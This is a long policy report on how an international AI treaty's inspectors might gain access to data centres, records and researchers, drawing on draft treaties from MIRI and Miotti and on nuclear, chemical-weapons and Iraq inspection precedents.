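# Inspection powers for an international AI treaty: access to sites, people and data, and refusal as a breach

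## What an AI inspection body would do, and where the idea of full access comes from

An AI inspection body would be an organisation, or a group of states acting together, with treaty powers to check whether states keep their promises to limit artificial intelligence. No such body exists, but since 2023 researchers have drafted treaties that would create one. They have taken much of the design from nuclear and chemical arms control, where inspectors already visit plants, examine records and report to councils of states. Any such treaty has to settle what the inspectors may see, whom they may question, which records they may demand, and what happens when a party (a state that has joined the treaty) answers late or refuses.

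### What an agreement might restrict

Advanced AI depends on equipment that inspectors could, in principle, find and count. A data centre is a building that houses many computers and their power and cooling systems. AI chips are processors designed mainly for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. A training run adjusts a model's internal numbers until the model performs well. FLOP, short for floating-point operations, is a count of the calculations in that run. Model weights are the model's internal numbers at the end of the run, and anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run the model.

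One detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that argues for halting the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the limit is below what developers had already used by 2025. The agreement would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or the equivalent in other chips, outside a monitored facility. It would outlaw research that leads toward superintelligence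 or that would make the agreement harder to verify.

The chip limit exists largely to make the training limit enforceable. An earlier MIRI text, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rates one H100 at 990 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. At full speed, sixteen of them would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. In practice they would take longer, since chips rarely run at full speed. A developer might get around the chip limit by linking many small clusters, so inspectors would have to search for unreported sites as well as visit reported ones. The research ban addresses improvements in algorithms, which yield a more capable model from the same number of operations and so make a fixed training limit less protective each year.

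Scher and colleagues assume little trust between the United States and China, and they expect every party to want proof that the others are running no secret project. Satellites and a state's other intelligence tools, which arms-control treaties call national technical means, can help to locate a large data centre. They are much less likely to show whether its chips are running an existing model for customers, which the agreement would allow, or training a new one. Scher and colleagues still think verification is practical, because frontier development takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain. That reasoning works well for hardware but is much weaker for research, which may leave no trace beyond notes, code and the memories of the people who did it. For research, they rely on interviews and whistleblowers, among other methods.

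### Declaration, inspection, report and finding

Checking starts with a state's own account of what it has. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft would give each party 120 days from the treaty's entry into force to hand over a register of every chip cluster above the 16-H100 limit. The register would list the chips' location, type and quantity, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. The party would have to update it at least every 90 days. A site on the register is "declared", and one the party has left off is "undeclared".

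Inspectors then compare the register with what they find. In routine inspections, they make scheduled or random visits to declared sites, and no suspicion is needed. If another party has a specific doubt, it can request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any suspected site.

For decades, nuclear inspectors have started with a state's own reports and then checked them. The NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reprints the model agreement that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses for parties to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Under that agreement, a state first reports all of its nuclear material. It then reports changes in its stock within 30 days of the end of the month in which they occur, and keeps its records for at least five years. Inspectors check the reports against the records and measure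 the material themselves. Their technical conclusion for each accounting area gives the amount of "material unaccounted for" over a given period and the limits of accuracy.

An AI inspectorate could count chips against a register in much the same way, but the count would be weaker evidence of compliance. Plutonium has to leave its declared store to go into a weapon, whereas a chip can be used for a banned training run without leaving its declared rack. Inspectors would therefore need evidence of how chips were used as well as where they were, which is the main reason AI proposals put so much weight on data.

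After an inspection, the inspectors report the facts and governments decide whether they amount to a violation. Under Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute, the agency's founding treaty, inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, the council of member states that oversees the agency. If the Board finds that non-compliance has occurred, it calls on the state to put things right and informs all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. In arms control, the Board's decision is called a non-compliance finding.

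### Article XII.A.6 and the agreements that narrowed it

The idea that inspectors should be able to go anywhere and question anyone comes from Article XII.A.6 of the IAEA Statute. It gives inspectors "access at all times to all places and data and to any person" whose occupation involves the materials, equipment or facilities under safeguards (the agency's term for its system of checks). The state may send its own officials along, provided they do not delay or impede the inspectors. A conference at United Nations headquarters approved the Statute on 23 October 1956, and it came into force on 29 July 1957 (IAEA, 2014).

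The sentence covers sites, records and people. An AI treaty would need the same range of access, because chips are kept in buildings, training runs leave logs, and researchers carry knowledge of their work in their heads. On its own, though, the sentence is misleading about what nuclear inspectors can do.

Even in 1956, the right applied only to projects that the agency assisted and to other arrangements where the parties asked it to apply safeguards, and only to the extent relevant to each. It was part of a bargain in which a state accepted inspectors in return for uranium, equipment or expertise. If the state broke the terms, the agency could suspend the help and take the materials back. States that already own their AI chips would not have received comparable help from an inspection body. Scher and colleagues suggest offering access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses as a benefit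 of joining. This would restore a little of the bargain for countries without many chips, but would offer little to the United States or China.

Later documents narrowed the right. The agency's 1965 safeguards system (INFCIRC/66) bound a state only to the provisions incorporated in that state's own safeguards agreement. It limited the number, length and intensity of inspections to the minimum consistent with effective safeguards, and barred inspectors from operating a facility or directing its staff.

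The model agreement for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, INFCIRC/153, limited access further. Paragraph 76(c) confines routine inspectors to the accounting and operating records and to "strategic points", which are places in a facility that the agency and the state have agreed beforehand. Other paragraphs allow at most one routine inspection a year at a facility that holds or handles no more than five effective kilograms (a weighted measure of quantity) of nuclear material a year, and cap routine inspection of a reactor at one-sixth of an inspector's working year. The NPT Briefing Book text also lists what inspectors may do on site: examine records, take measurements, check instruments, use surveillance and containment devices, and apply other objective methods that have been shown to be feasible. It gives them no express right to question anybody and has no counterpart to the Statute's "any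 person".

If the agency considers the state's information inadequate, it can seek a special inspection under paragraph 77. It must first consult the state, and it obtains the extra access "in agreement with the State". A dispute over whether the access is needed can go to the Board or to arbitrators, and urgent cases have a separate procedure.

Access was narrower partly because the 1965 document required the agency to avoid hampering a state's economic or technological development and to take every precaution to protect commercial secrets. Narrower access also suited the purpose of INFCIRC/153, which was to determine whether significant quantities of material had gone missing from peaceful use. Measurements at a few well-chosen points can show this for material the state has declared, but they reveal very little about material it has hidden.

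A later agreement, the Additional Protocol, addressed hidden material by opening more locations to inspectors, without returning to the 1956 wording. According to the extract in PNNL's *A Retrospective of INFCIRCs 153 and 540*, inspectors may visit certain locations "on a selective basis" to assure themselves that no undeclared nuclear material is there, but they may not check a state's declarations "mechanistically or systematically". National law can add further limits. The United States statute implementing the Protocol, in the copy on Counsel Stack, excludes personnel data and research data from inspections unless the Protocol requires them. That exclusion may matter little when inspecting a reactor, but research data would be much of what inspectors came to see at an AI company.

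### The draft AI treaties

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) notes that in 2023 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, backed the idea of an AI organisation similar to the IAEA. The comparison leaves open what powers such a body would have, since the IAEA's powers under its Statute are very different from those under INFCIRC/153. Andrea Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture, wrote his draft treaty as a template for governments that might agree to ban AI development above a set amount of computing. It sets the ceiling at 10^24 FLOP and would have states regulate developers from 10^21 FLOP upward.

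The draft treaty leaves inspection powers to a later negotiation. Article V commits parties to report the amount and location of their large concentrations of advanced hardware, through a procedure that must allow comprehensive verification at declared facilities and the detection of secret ones. But Article V.4 only recognises the need for a protocol under which independent evaluators could investigate inside a party's borders, and commits the parties to negotiate one in good faith. Article VI does the same for the agency that would enforce the treaty. A government that ratified this text would have to make declarations from the start, but would have no obligations to inspectors until a second negotiation succeeded.

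Both drafts set a ceiling of 10^24 operations, but they count operations differently. Miotti's draft counts 32-bit operations. The MIRI book-site text uses either the total converted to 16-bit equivalents or the number of operations in the format used, whichever is higher. The same training run could therefore exceed one ceiling but not the other, and an inspection body would need an agreed counting rule before it could accuse anyone of a violation.

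MIRI's proposal exists in two versions, which make inspectors answerable to different bodies. The September 2025 version appeared on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book which argues that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction. Under Article III of that version, the parties would set up a central International Superintelligence Agency with a conference of all parties, an executive council of 15 states, and a technical secretariat employing the specialists. The council would approve challenge inspections. Five of its seats would go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten to elected members. The draft takes this three-part structure from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons and the council's decision-making procedures from the IAEA.

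In their November 2025 paper, Scher and colleagues center the agreement on a coalition led by the United States and China. Those two countries are the first members of the executive council, which may admit others later. A technical body still coordinates restrictions and verification, but the agreement gives special support to the two countries' independent efforts to check compliance. Scher and colleagues favor a small council because the agreement can adapt faster when fewer states must consent to a change.

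The annotations to the September text had already described the trade-off. A central agency can pool confidential intelligence and may build trust over time, but governments may doubt its independence from its most powerful members or refuse to give it so much authority. A treaty between only the United States and China would require each to give up less autonomy and reveal less of its activity. But every other state would have to rely on verification that those two control, which could make a finding against a third country hard to accept. A central agency would not fully avoid this problem, because both powers would sit on its council.

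The September text states that its drafters are not policymakers or well versed in international law, and that its numerical thresholds are guesses. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist and that advances in AI could make the agreement less effective. Both texts, like Miotti's, aim at prohibition. States that wanted only safety testing or advance notice of large training runs could probably manage with less intrusive inspections than MIRI proposes.

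### The situation in late 2026

As of October 2026, no treaty in force gives international inspectors access to AI facilities. The closest to a general AI treaty is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, which the Council of Europe (2024), a human-rights organisation of 46 states, opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The Council of Europe describes it as the first legally binding international treaty in the field. It binds only those who ratify it, and only once it has entered into force. According to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, that requires five ratifications, three of them by Council of Europe members. The European Union ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). In October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's entry for the *Council of Europe Framework Convention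 on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories, including the United States and the United Kingdom, but only one ratification, the EU's.

The convention has no inspectorate. Each party reports on its own measures within two years of joining and periodically after that, and a Conference of the Parties discusses how the treaty is working and makes recommendations. Inspectors would have little to do under the convention's present scope. It excludes national defence and lets parties exempt activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A large training run for an unreleased model would normally fall within the research exclusion.

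Governments agreed on this text after about two years of negotiation. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) reports that the United States, supported by Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, pressed for flexibility, especially over private companies, while many EU members preferred wide participation to an ambitious treaty that few would join. Hoxtell expects the exemptions for private companies and national security to weaken the convention's effect. An inspection treaty would have to cover both areas. It would also need China, which Hoxtell counts among the major AI powers absent from this convention.

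## Access to installations: which sites, at what notice, and who may enter

Drafters of an AI agreement can borrow existing rules for entering sites. Nuclear and chemical inspectors have worked under such rules for decades, and the UN Security Council imposed a much harsher set on Iraq. Each set specifies what can prompt a visit, who must approve it, how much notice the state gets, and how much of the site inspectors may see.

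### Nuclear sites

A routine nuclear inspection, which checks a state's reports and material, needs no vote. *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (IAEA, INFCIRC/153, 1972) requires inspectors to give 24 hours' notice before visiting sealed stores of plutonium or of uranium enriched above 5 per cent, or the larger plants that process those materials. They must give a week's notice everywhere else, including at reactors. The notice names the inspectors, the facilities and the dates.

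Paragraph 84 also allows the agency to make some routine inspections without warning, on the principle of random sampling. Whenever practicable, however, the agency tells the state in advance the general periods when it plans to inspect, so the surprise is only partial. On arrival, the inspectors are still confined to the agreed strategic points and the records.

Inspectors have wider access at the beginning. Until the agency and the state have agreed on the strategic points, the agency may carry out "ad hoc" inspections, with a week's notice, at any location where the state's first report indicates nuclear material. The two sides are supposed to settle the details within 90 days. An AI treaty could do the same, so that inspectors could check the first chip registers before the two sides had negotiated arrangements for each data centre.

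Paragraph 73 allows special inspections when information is inadequate or when the state itself has reported something unusual, such as a possible loss of material. The IAEA gives notice "as promptly as possible" after the required consultation, and the text sets no limit in hours. The process can stall if the state does not agree to the extra access. If the dispute goes to arbitration, each side has 30 days to name an arbitrator, and those two have another 30 to choose a chairman, so two months can pass before a tribunal exists. The Board of Governors can cut this short by deciding that action is essential and urgent and calling on the state to act without delay.

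The Additional Protocol, which most states with such agreements have since accepted, created a faster kind of visit called complementary access. The agency can seek it without a Board vote, either to check that a place has no undeclared nuclear material or activities or to resolve a question about a state's declaration. According to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*, the agency must give at least 24 hours' notice before visiting a location outside the state's declared sites, and at least two hours, or less in exceptional circumstances, for certain inspections at declared facilities. Under Article 4 of the Protocol, the two-hour rule covers places on a site that inspectors are already visiting for another purpose.

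The Protocol lets the agency name any location but limits what inspectors may do there. At a place the state has not declared, Article 5 provides for environmental sampling, which means collecting dust, soil, water or air and testing it for nuclear traces. A state that cannot provide access must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency at a neighbouring location or by other means. Sampling is effective at detecting a hidden enrichment plant because uranium particles cling to surfaces, but a swab from a server room would reveal nothing about what the servers had computed. An AI treaty that copied Article 5 would therefore give inspectors almost no useful power at a suspected data centre, unless its drafters replaced sampling with a right to examine equipment and records.

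States can also reject individual inspectors. Under INFCIRC/153, the agency proposes each inspector by name, and the state has 30 days to answer. If the state objects, then or at any later time, the agency must propose somebody else. If repeated objections impede inspections, the Director General can refer them to the Board. The Additional Protocol reversed the default, so a state that does not object within three months is treated as having accepted the inspector.

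### Chemical sites and Iraq

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, gives each party "the right to request an on-site challenge inspection of any facility or location" under another party's control (quoted by Scher and colleagues). The only permitted purpose is to resolve a question about possible non-compliance. Only governments can request a challenge inspection, not the convention's own staff, whereas the IAEA's staff can ask for special inspections and complementary access themselves.

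Under Article IX of the convention, the requested inspection goes ahead unless the executive council stops it within 12 hours. The council can do so only if three-quarters of all its members consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. Neither the accusing state nor the accused state takes part in that decision.

Part X of the convention's Verification Annex sets the deadlines. The inspected party learns the location of the site at least 12 hours before the inspectors reach its point of entry, usually an airport. If it objects to the boundary that the accuser has drawn around the site, it has 24 hours from their arrival to propose another, and it must bring them to that one within 36 hours of arrival. If the two sides still disagree 72 hours after the inspectors get there, the inspected party's boundary stands, but it must by then give them some access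 inside the original one. That access must come within 108 hours of their arrival at the point of entry. Counting the 12 hours' notice, a party can delay access inside the original boundary for five days without missing a deadline.

Once inside, the inspectors have up to 84 hours unless both sides agree to more. Under managed access, they negotiate limits on what they can see so that unrelated secrets stay hidden. The annex excludes nationals of the accusing and accused states from the team, and a party may no longer object to individual members once it has received notice of an inspection.

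After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council removed nearly all of these limits for Iraq. Resolution 707, of August 1991, demanded that Iraq give inspectors immediate, unconditional and unrestricted access to any area, facility, equipment, record or means of transport they wanted to inspect. Resolution 1441, of November 2002, repeated the demand, added underground sites and required the same access to presidential sites as to all others. Inspectors could enter without a specific doubt, a vote or a notice period, and they chose their own teams. They could also freeze a site by declaring an exclusion zone around it, where Iraq had to suspend ground and air movement so that nobody could change or remove anything.

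The Security Council imposed these terms on a defeated Iraq under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to bind a country without that country's consent. The United States and China can each veto such a resolution, so the Council could not impose similar access on the two countries with the most advanced AI. Drafters can still borrow individual powers from the resolutions, and the power to freeze a site is probably the most useful for AI.

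### Declared sites under the MIRI agreement

Notice periods would hardly matter at declared data centres, because Article VII of the agreement by Scher and colleagues would require parties to accept continuous on-site verification of how their chips are used. The methods may include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. For a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, inspectors representing the United States and China would have to be at the facility and approve the run in writing before it began, and either could withhold approval.

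The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a domestic regulator, keeps two resident inspectors at each American commercial nuclear power plant. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated a class of American and Soviet missiles, is a closer precedent for the AI proposal because its inspectors were foreign. Thirty Americans lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, for thirteen years, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. They could weigh, and in some cases X-ray, vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, but they had no right to enter the factory. Inspectors outside a data centre could similarly measure its power, heat and network traffic. Scher and colleagues think such measurements would offer clues, but that reasonable assurance would probably require instruments or people inside.

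The agreement also tries to make sites easier to reach. It might, for instance, require that verification teams can get to any declared cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. Parties may not spread their chips over so many places that nobody can monitor them all. Inspectors would have access to transport hubs and chip factories as well as data centres. Parties would announce any transfer of chips at least 14 days ahead so that inspectors could watch it.

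These rules would be hard to apply to military and intelligence data centres and to sites in Taiwan. Military and intelligence data centres may exceed the 16-chip limit while doing work unrelated to AI, and Article VII would allow more automated monitoring of them and less physical access for foreigners. Scher and colleagues concede that other parties might see this as unfair. It would also give a cheating government an obvious place to hide a training run. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but it is not a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and would probably not formally join an AI agreement either. IAEA inspectors nonetheless visit its nuclear facilities under a three-way arrangement with the United States, and Scher and colleagues suggest a similar one for chips.

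### Challenge inspections under Article X.3

For suspected sites, Article X.3 of MIRI's draft is modelled on the CWC but changes who decides and how quickly inspectors get in. The process starts with "credible information about dangerous AI activities", which can come from a party or from the inspection body's own analysts, who collect intelligence and whistleblowers' reports. The executive council may then ask for more information, propose an inspection or drop the matter. If it calls for an inspection, the state where the site is located must grant access within 24 hours. During those hours, others may keep the site under surveillance, and officials may search any people or vehicles that leave. This is stricter than the CWC, which exempts departing people and their private cars from searches.

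Both the inspected party and the party that requested the inspection must approve the inspectors. The inspection body is supposed to keep lists of approved people ready. However, the article has no remedy if a party approves nobody, or only people who know little about AI. Under INFCIRC/153, repeated objections at least go to the Board, and the CWC forbids objections to inspectors after notice of an inspection.

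A party would face at most 20 challenge inspections a year, counting requests from all other parties. The cap would protect it from harassment, but poorly chosen requests could use up the allowance. After the twentieth inspection, a party could operate a hidden cluster without risking another challenge inspection until the next year, unless the council raised the limit.

The two versions of the proposal differ most over the approval needed to conduct an inspection or change the annual cap. The September 2025 text, *Article X* from If Anyone Builds It, requires a majority of the executive council for either decision. Eight votes would be enough on the 15-member council planned for that version, so the inspected party could not block an inspection with its single vote. The November version by Scher and colleagues requires consensus for both decisions.

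Under that version, a council member could block its own inspection, because Article III has no clause excluding members from decisions about themselves. China and the United States, as the council's first members, could therefore each veto inspections on their own territory or an ally's. Countries outside the council would have no veto, so the rule would be strictest for the states least able to build superintelligence.

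Changing consensus to a majority would not solve this problem on a council of two, where a majority is both members. If the inspected party were excluded from the vote, its rival would decide alone, so each power could inspect the other whenever it liked, up to the annual cap. The United States and Russia accepted something similar in the 2010 New START treaty, which let each side make up to 18 inspections a year at the other's declared nuclear bases without needing approval. Suspected sites are more sensitive than declared bases, and both powers may be unwilling to open them on demand. But a fixed number of guaranteed inspections would be a stronger check than 20 inspections that the suspect can veto.

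Besides allowing challenge inspections, Scher and colleagues' agreement forbids interference with the two powers' own intelligence work and gives both powers all the information that the technical body receives. A veto would also raise suspicion, since a government with nothing to hide has less reason to use it. But the accuser would still lack evidence, and other governments would have no inspectors' report to judge by.

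### One suspected data centre under three sets of rules

Suppose satellite images and electricity data point to a warehouse holding 10,000 H100 chips that its government has left off the register. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a site of about this size. They are unsure about a site with 1,000 chips, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. The chips in the warehouse could reach the prohibited 10^24 FLOP in about 28 hours, while 16 H100s running at the same speed per chip would take two years.

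| | CWC challenge inspection | Additional Protocol, undeclared location | MIRI Article X.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council stop it within 12 hours | The agency, without a vote | The council must approve, with no deadline for its decision |
| Warning before entry | At least 12 hours before inspectors reach the country | At least 24 hours | No minimum |
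| Latest lawful entry | 108 hours after inspectors reach the country | No fixed limit in hours | 24 hours after the council's call |
| Watch on the exits | The inspected party records departing vehicles from 12 hours after arrival; inspectors take over at the boundary | None | From the council's call, including searches of people |

The Additional Protocol and Article X.3 both set a 24-hour limit, but in opposite directions. The Additional Protocol requires the agency to give at least 24 hours' warning, which protects the state, while Article X.3 allows the state to keep inspectors waiting for no more than 24 hours. An inspection body that adopted both rules would have to announce each visit exactly 24 hours ahead, with no margin for travel delays.

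Under the CWC's timetable, the warehouse's operator could complete four runs of 10^24 FLOP between the notice and the last lawful moment of entry, whereas under MIRI's it could not quite finish one started when the council called for the inspection. The advantage of MIRI's timetable depends on the council acting promptly, and the accused state may hear of the accusation while the council is still debating it. The accuser can first ask for an explanation under a separate procedure in the agreement, though Article X.3 does not require this. Asking warns the suspect and gives it five days to reply.

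Searches at the exits would also require someone close enough to carry them out. Officials at the nearest embassy might arrive within hours, but a team from abroad could take most of the day. The November text allows searches by officials "from a Party" without specifying which one, so the inspected state could claim that its own police were conducting them.

Much of the evidence would survive either timetable. The building, its cooling plant and its electricity connection would still be there after five days. The chips probably would be too, since removing them would mean trucking out some 1,250 eight-chip servers in view of anyone watching the gate. Inspectors could compare the chips' serial numbers with the register and the manufacturer's sales records. Unless the site generated its own power, the electricity supplier would also have a record of its consumption that the operator could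 not alter or delete.

Those traces would be enough to prove one violation. Under the MIRI rules, a cluster of more than 16 H100s outside a declared facility is illegal whatever its use, so inspectors who found the warehouse full of chips would not need to know what the chips had been running.

The evidence inspectors would need to prove an illegal training run may disappear. An operator can delete or alter the logs that record which jobs ran, when and on which chips in minutes, because they are ordinary files. The operator could also send a finished model abroad over a network cable without guards at the gate seeing anything. The cabling inside the building can also be evidence. Scher and colleagues note that, with 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does. Fast links throughout a hall would therefore suggest that it had been equipped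 for training. Removing them would take longer than deleting logs, but technicians could unplug many of them in a day.

Cutting the notice from 24 hours to two would therefore do little to save the logs. A digital version of the freeze in Resolution 1441 would work better. It would impose a duty to preserve all records from the moment of the call and make deletion itself a violation. At declared sites, monitoring systems could store copies out of the operator's reach in advance. At a secret site, inspectors would still depend on backups, copies held by others and people willing to talk.

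### Who inspects, and what past treaties did

Who the inspectors are affects what they find and who believes them. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) looked for patterns in a database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre that covers 99 verified compliance mechanisms in 33 arms-control treaties from 1959 to 2015. They sort inspectors into three models. In the party-on-party model, states inspect each other. In the agreement-established model, the treaty creates a new organisation to carry out inspections, and in the delegated model it uses the inspectors of an existing one.

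Mutual inspection accounts for 95 per cent of the bilateral mechanisms. Institutions do the inspecting in 47.4 per cent of multilateral cases, compared with 4.9 per cent of bilateral ones. Andersson Sundén and colleagues give two reasons for the difference. Hundreds of mutual inspections are hard to coordinate, and a government finds it harder to dismiss a neutral secretariat's findings as politically motivated.

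A second team, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (2026), analysed the same 99 mechanisms at the same two-day research event in April 2026. In *Who Watches?*, they count 31 agreements where the other team counts 33, but the two teams' percentages match. In multilateral treaties, they find that 53 per cent of mechanisms are party-on-party, 26 per cent use a body that the treaty created, and 21 per cent use an outside body. Institutions carry out 9 of the 13 challenge verifications in the data, although they account for only 21 per cent of all mechanisms. Institutions' inspectors tend to have access to broader areas, while states that inspect each other tend to look more closely at particular items.

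This pattern makes sense because two nuclear powers counting each other's missiles know what they are looking for and where it should be. A team searching a suspected data centre lacks that knowledge, so it needs the broader access that treaties have more often given to institutions. The data favour the central agency in MIRI's September text for challenge inspections, and the US–Chinese arrangement in the November text for monitoring declared chips. The evidence for both is weak, because it comes from only thirteen cases and describes what treaties provided for, not whether inspectors caught anyone.

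Andersson Sundén and colleagues also report that institutional inspectors use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states inspecting each other. They propose an AI inspectorate that would rely mainly on remote monitoring. A "Global AI Monitoring Network" would gather data on electricity grids, chip exports and the use of cloud services, along with measurements that companies volunteered. On-site inspection would be secondary. Inspectors would visit sites in response to an anomaly or a party's request, and would make routine visits to the most important facilities.

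Their most distinctive proposal is that an unusual pattern in the computing data would automatically trigger a challenge inspection. They argue that states have historically not used their formal right to a challenge inspection when the suspected violator had a powerful patron, so verification cannot depend on a government's willingness to make the accusation. The CWC partly addresses this problem by letting inspections proceed unless the council stops them, but a state still has to request one, and no state did in the convention's first 25 years.

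An automatic trigger would spare governments the diplomatic damage of accusing China or the United States. It would also avoid the veto in the November MIRI text, provided the council could not cancel the inspection. But it would work best at declared sites and on national grids that report honestly, where the data are best. A government that hid a cluster behind a steel mill's electricity connection might never set it off. A trigger sensitive enough to catch such a site would also send inspectors to many innocent factories. Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave the calibration to later work, and governments are unlikely to accept automatic inspections until they have seen how often the trigger gives false alarms.

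Even with access, inspectors would need the expertise to understand what they saw. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, inspectors at the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior machine-learning engineers at frontier AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also loses expertise because it limits its inspectors to seven years' service. AI inspectors would often have to judge whether a system with legitimate uses was dangerous, whereas chemical inspectors can test for sarin, which has no civilian use. Their procedures would also need continual revision as the technology changed. The right to reject inspectors would be more damaging in AI than in chemistry, because so few qualified people work outside the companies.

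### The case for starting late and small

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield (2024), a researcher at the University of Cambridge, describes an International AI Agency that would grow in five phases, with on-site inspections only in the last. First, national AI safety institutes would test new models and cooperate with one another, and governments would agree on standards at summits. The agency would then start to monitor compliance, at first by checking that companies had published what they promised, and later through remote cryptographic checks that do not reveal what a chip is computing.

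Belfield would confine inspections to the largest clusters. Inspectors might check only randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering with the remote monitoring. They would have little opportunity to learn trade secrets, and the system could concentrate on perhaps five to ten companies. States would have a reason to cooperate, because those that did not meet the agency's standards could not import the most advanced chips. Belfield thinks the agency is more likely to consist of US allies than to include China.

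Belfield draws on the history of arms control. The nuclear inspection system took years to build, and the IAEA adopted INFCIRC/153 only thirteen years after its founding. Soviet objections to on-site inspections obstructed agreements during the Cold War, and those the superpowers reached in the early 1970s relied on satellites and other intelligence for verification. In the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against a verification protocol for biological weapons to protect its trade secrets. A treaty that demanded entry everywhere from the first day could meet the same resistance and end up with no inspections at all.

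The nuclear precedent also shows the risk of waiting. France and China both tested their first nuclear weapons while the IAEA was still developing its system. Neither would likely have accepted inspectors anyway, but the example is still worrying if a few years of unchecked AI development could be decisive. Scher and colleagues expect monitoring to become harder and more expensive, and perhaps impossible, the further AI advances before an agreement.

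Much of the disagreement stems from the size of the training runs that inspectors are supposed to prevent. Belfield is concerned with runs of about 10^26 FLOP and above, a hundred times MIRI's ceiling of 10^24. At the chip speeds that Scher and colleagues assume, the 10,000-chip warehouse would need nearly four months for a 10^26 run, and a cluster of 16 H100s would need about 200 years. Inspectors looking only for runs that large can safely ignore small sites, but those enforcing MIRI's ceiling can't, because a few hundred hidden chips could exceed it within weeks.

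Belfield accepts that the plan depends on frontier AI continuing to need enormous computing power. Significantly better algorithms, or methods that spread training over many sites, would weaken the case for the plan. Inspectors allowed into only the largest declared clusters would also not visit any secret ones, wherever the threshold was set.

The two approaches could be combined by bringing in sites in order of size. Scher and colleagues mention a variant in which parties would declare and centralise data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents within the first 10 days, and those with more than 10,000 in the next 30. Inspectors would begin where chips are easiest to find and gain experience before searching for small clusters. But a government planning to cheat would know which sites came last and would have extra time to move its chips there.

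## Access to individuals: interviews, whistleblowers and the tracking of researchers

An operator who deletes a data centre's logs to hide a training run still needs everyone who knew about it to keep quiet. The staff may know who ordered the run, where the finished model went and whether there is a second site. They may also know about research that needs no special building, such as a new training method that a few people developed on ordinary computers. UNMOVIC (2003), the UN commission that searched Iraq for chemical and biological weapons and banned missiles, similarly reported that it needed documents, physical evidence or testimony from the people involved to establish what had become of the country's old weapons.

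An interview can help even when the interviewee intends to lie. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains that an interviewee, unlike a whistleblower, who reveals a violation on purpose, may reveal one by accident, for example by giving an inconsistent answer. The more people share a secret, the harder it is for them all to tell the same story, and large AI projects involve many people. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 names 287 contributors, Meta's on Llama 3 names 529, and Google DeepMind's on Gemini names 1,254. Those lists probably leave out data-centre staff and suppliers. A government could reduce the risk of exposure by using a small, vetted group and watching it closely.

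The best witness depends on the suspected violation. AI researchers may notice that a declaration misdescribes a model they worked on. For a hidden cluster, Baker and colleagues also list as possible witnesses construction and maintenance workers, security staff, suppliers of chips and energy, and people in finance and procurement. The electricians at an unregistered warehouse of chips might tell inspectors more about it than a machine-learning researcher could.

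How far inspectors can believe a witness depends on the conditions of the interview. A government that chooses the witnesses can choose people who are loyal or know little. If a government official is in the room or the interview is taped, the witness has to think about how each answer will sound to the government. Even after a private interview, the government can retaliate against the witness and often the witness's family.

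### Interview rules for chemical plants and for Iraq

Part II of the Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex lets inspectors interview facility staff to establish relevant facts, but with the inspected party's representatives present. The party can object to a question as irrelevant. If the head of the inspection team insists that it is relevant, the team submits it in writing for the party to answer. Inspectors may note in their report any refusal to permit an interview or allow an answer, along with any explanation given. A plant chemist therefore has no right under the annex to speak to inspectors alone, and the rule does not cover retired chemists or ministry officials.

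For Iraq, the UN Security Council removed those limits in paragraph 5 of Resolution 1441, which required the government to provide "immediate, unimpeded, unrestricted, and private access to all officials and other persons" whom the inspectors wished to interview. The inspectors could choose how and where to hold interviews, including outside Iraq. They could also help interviewees and their families travel, and exclude Iraqi government observers. Including families mattered because a scientist interviewed abroad would be unlikely to speak freely if his children were still in Iraq.

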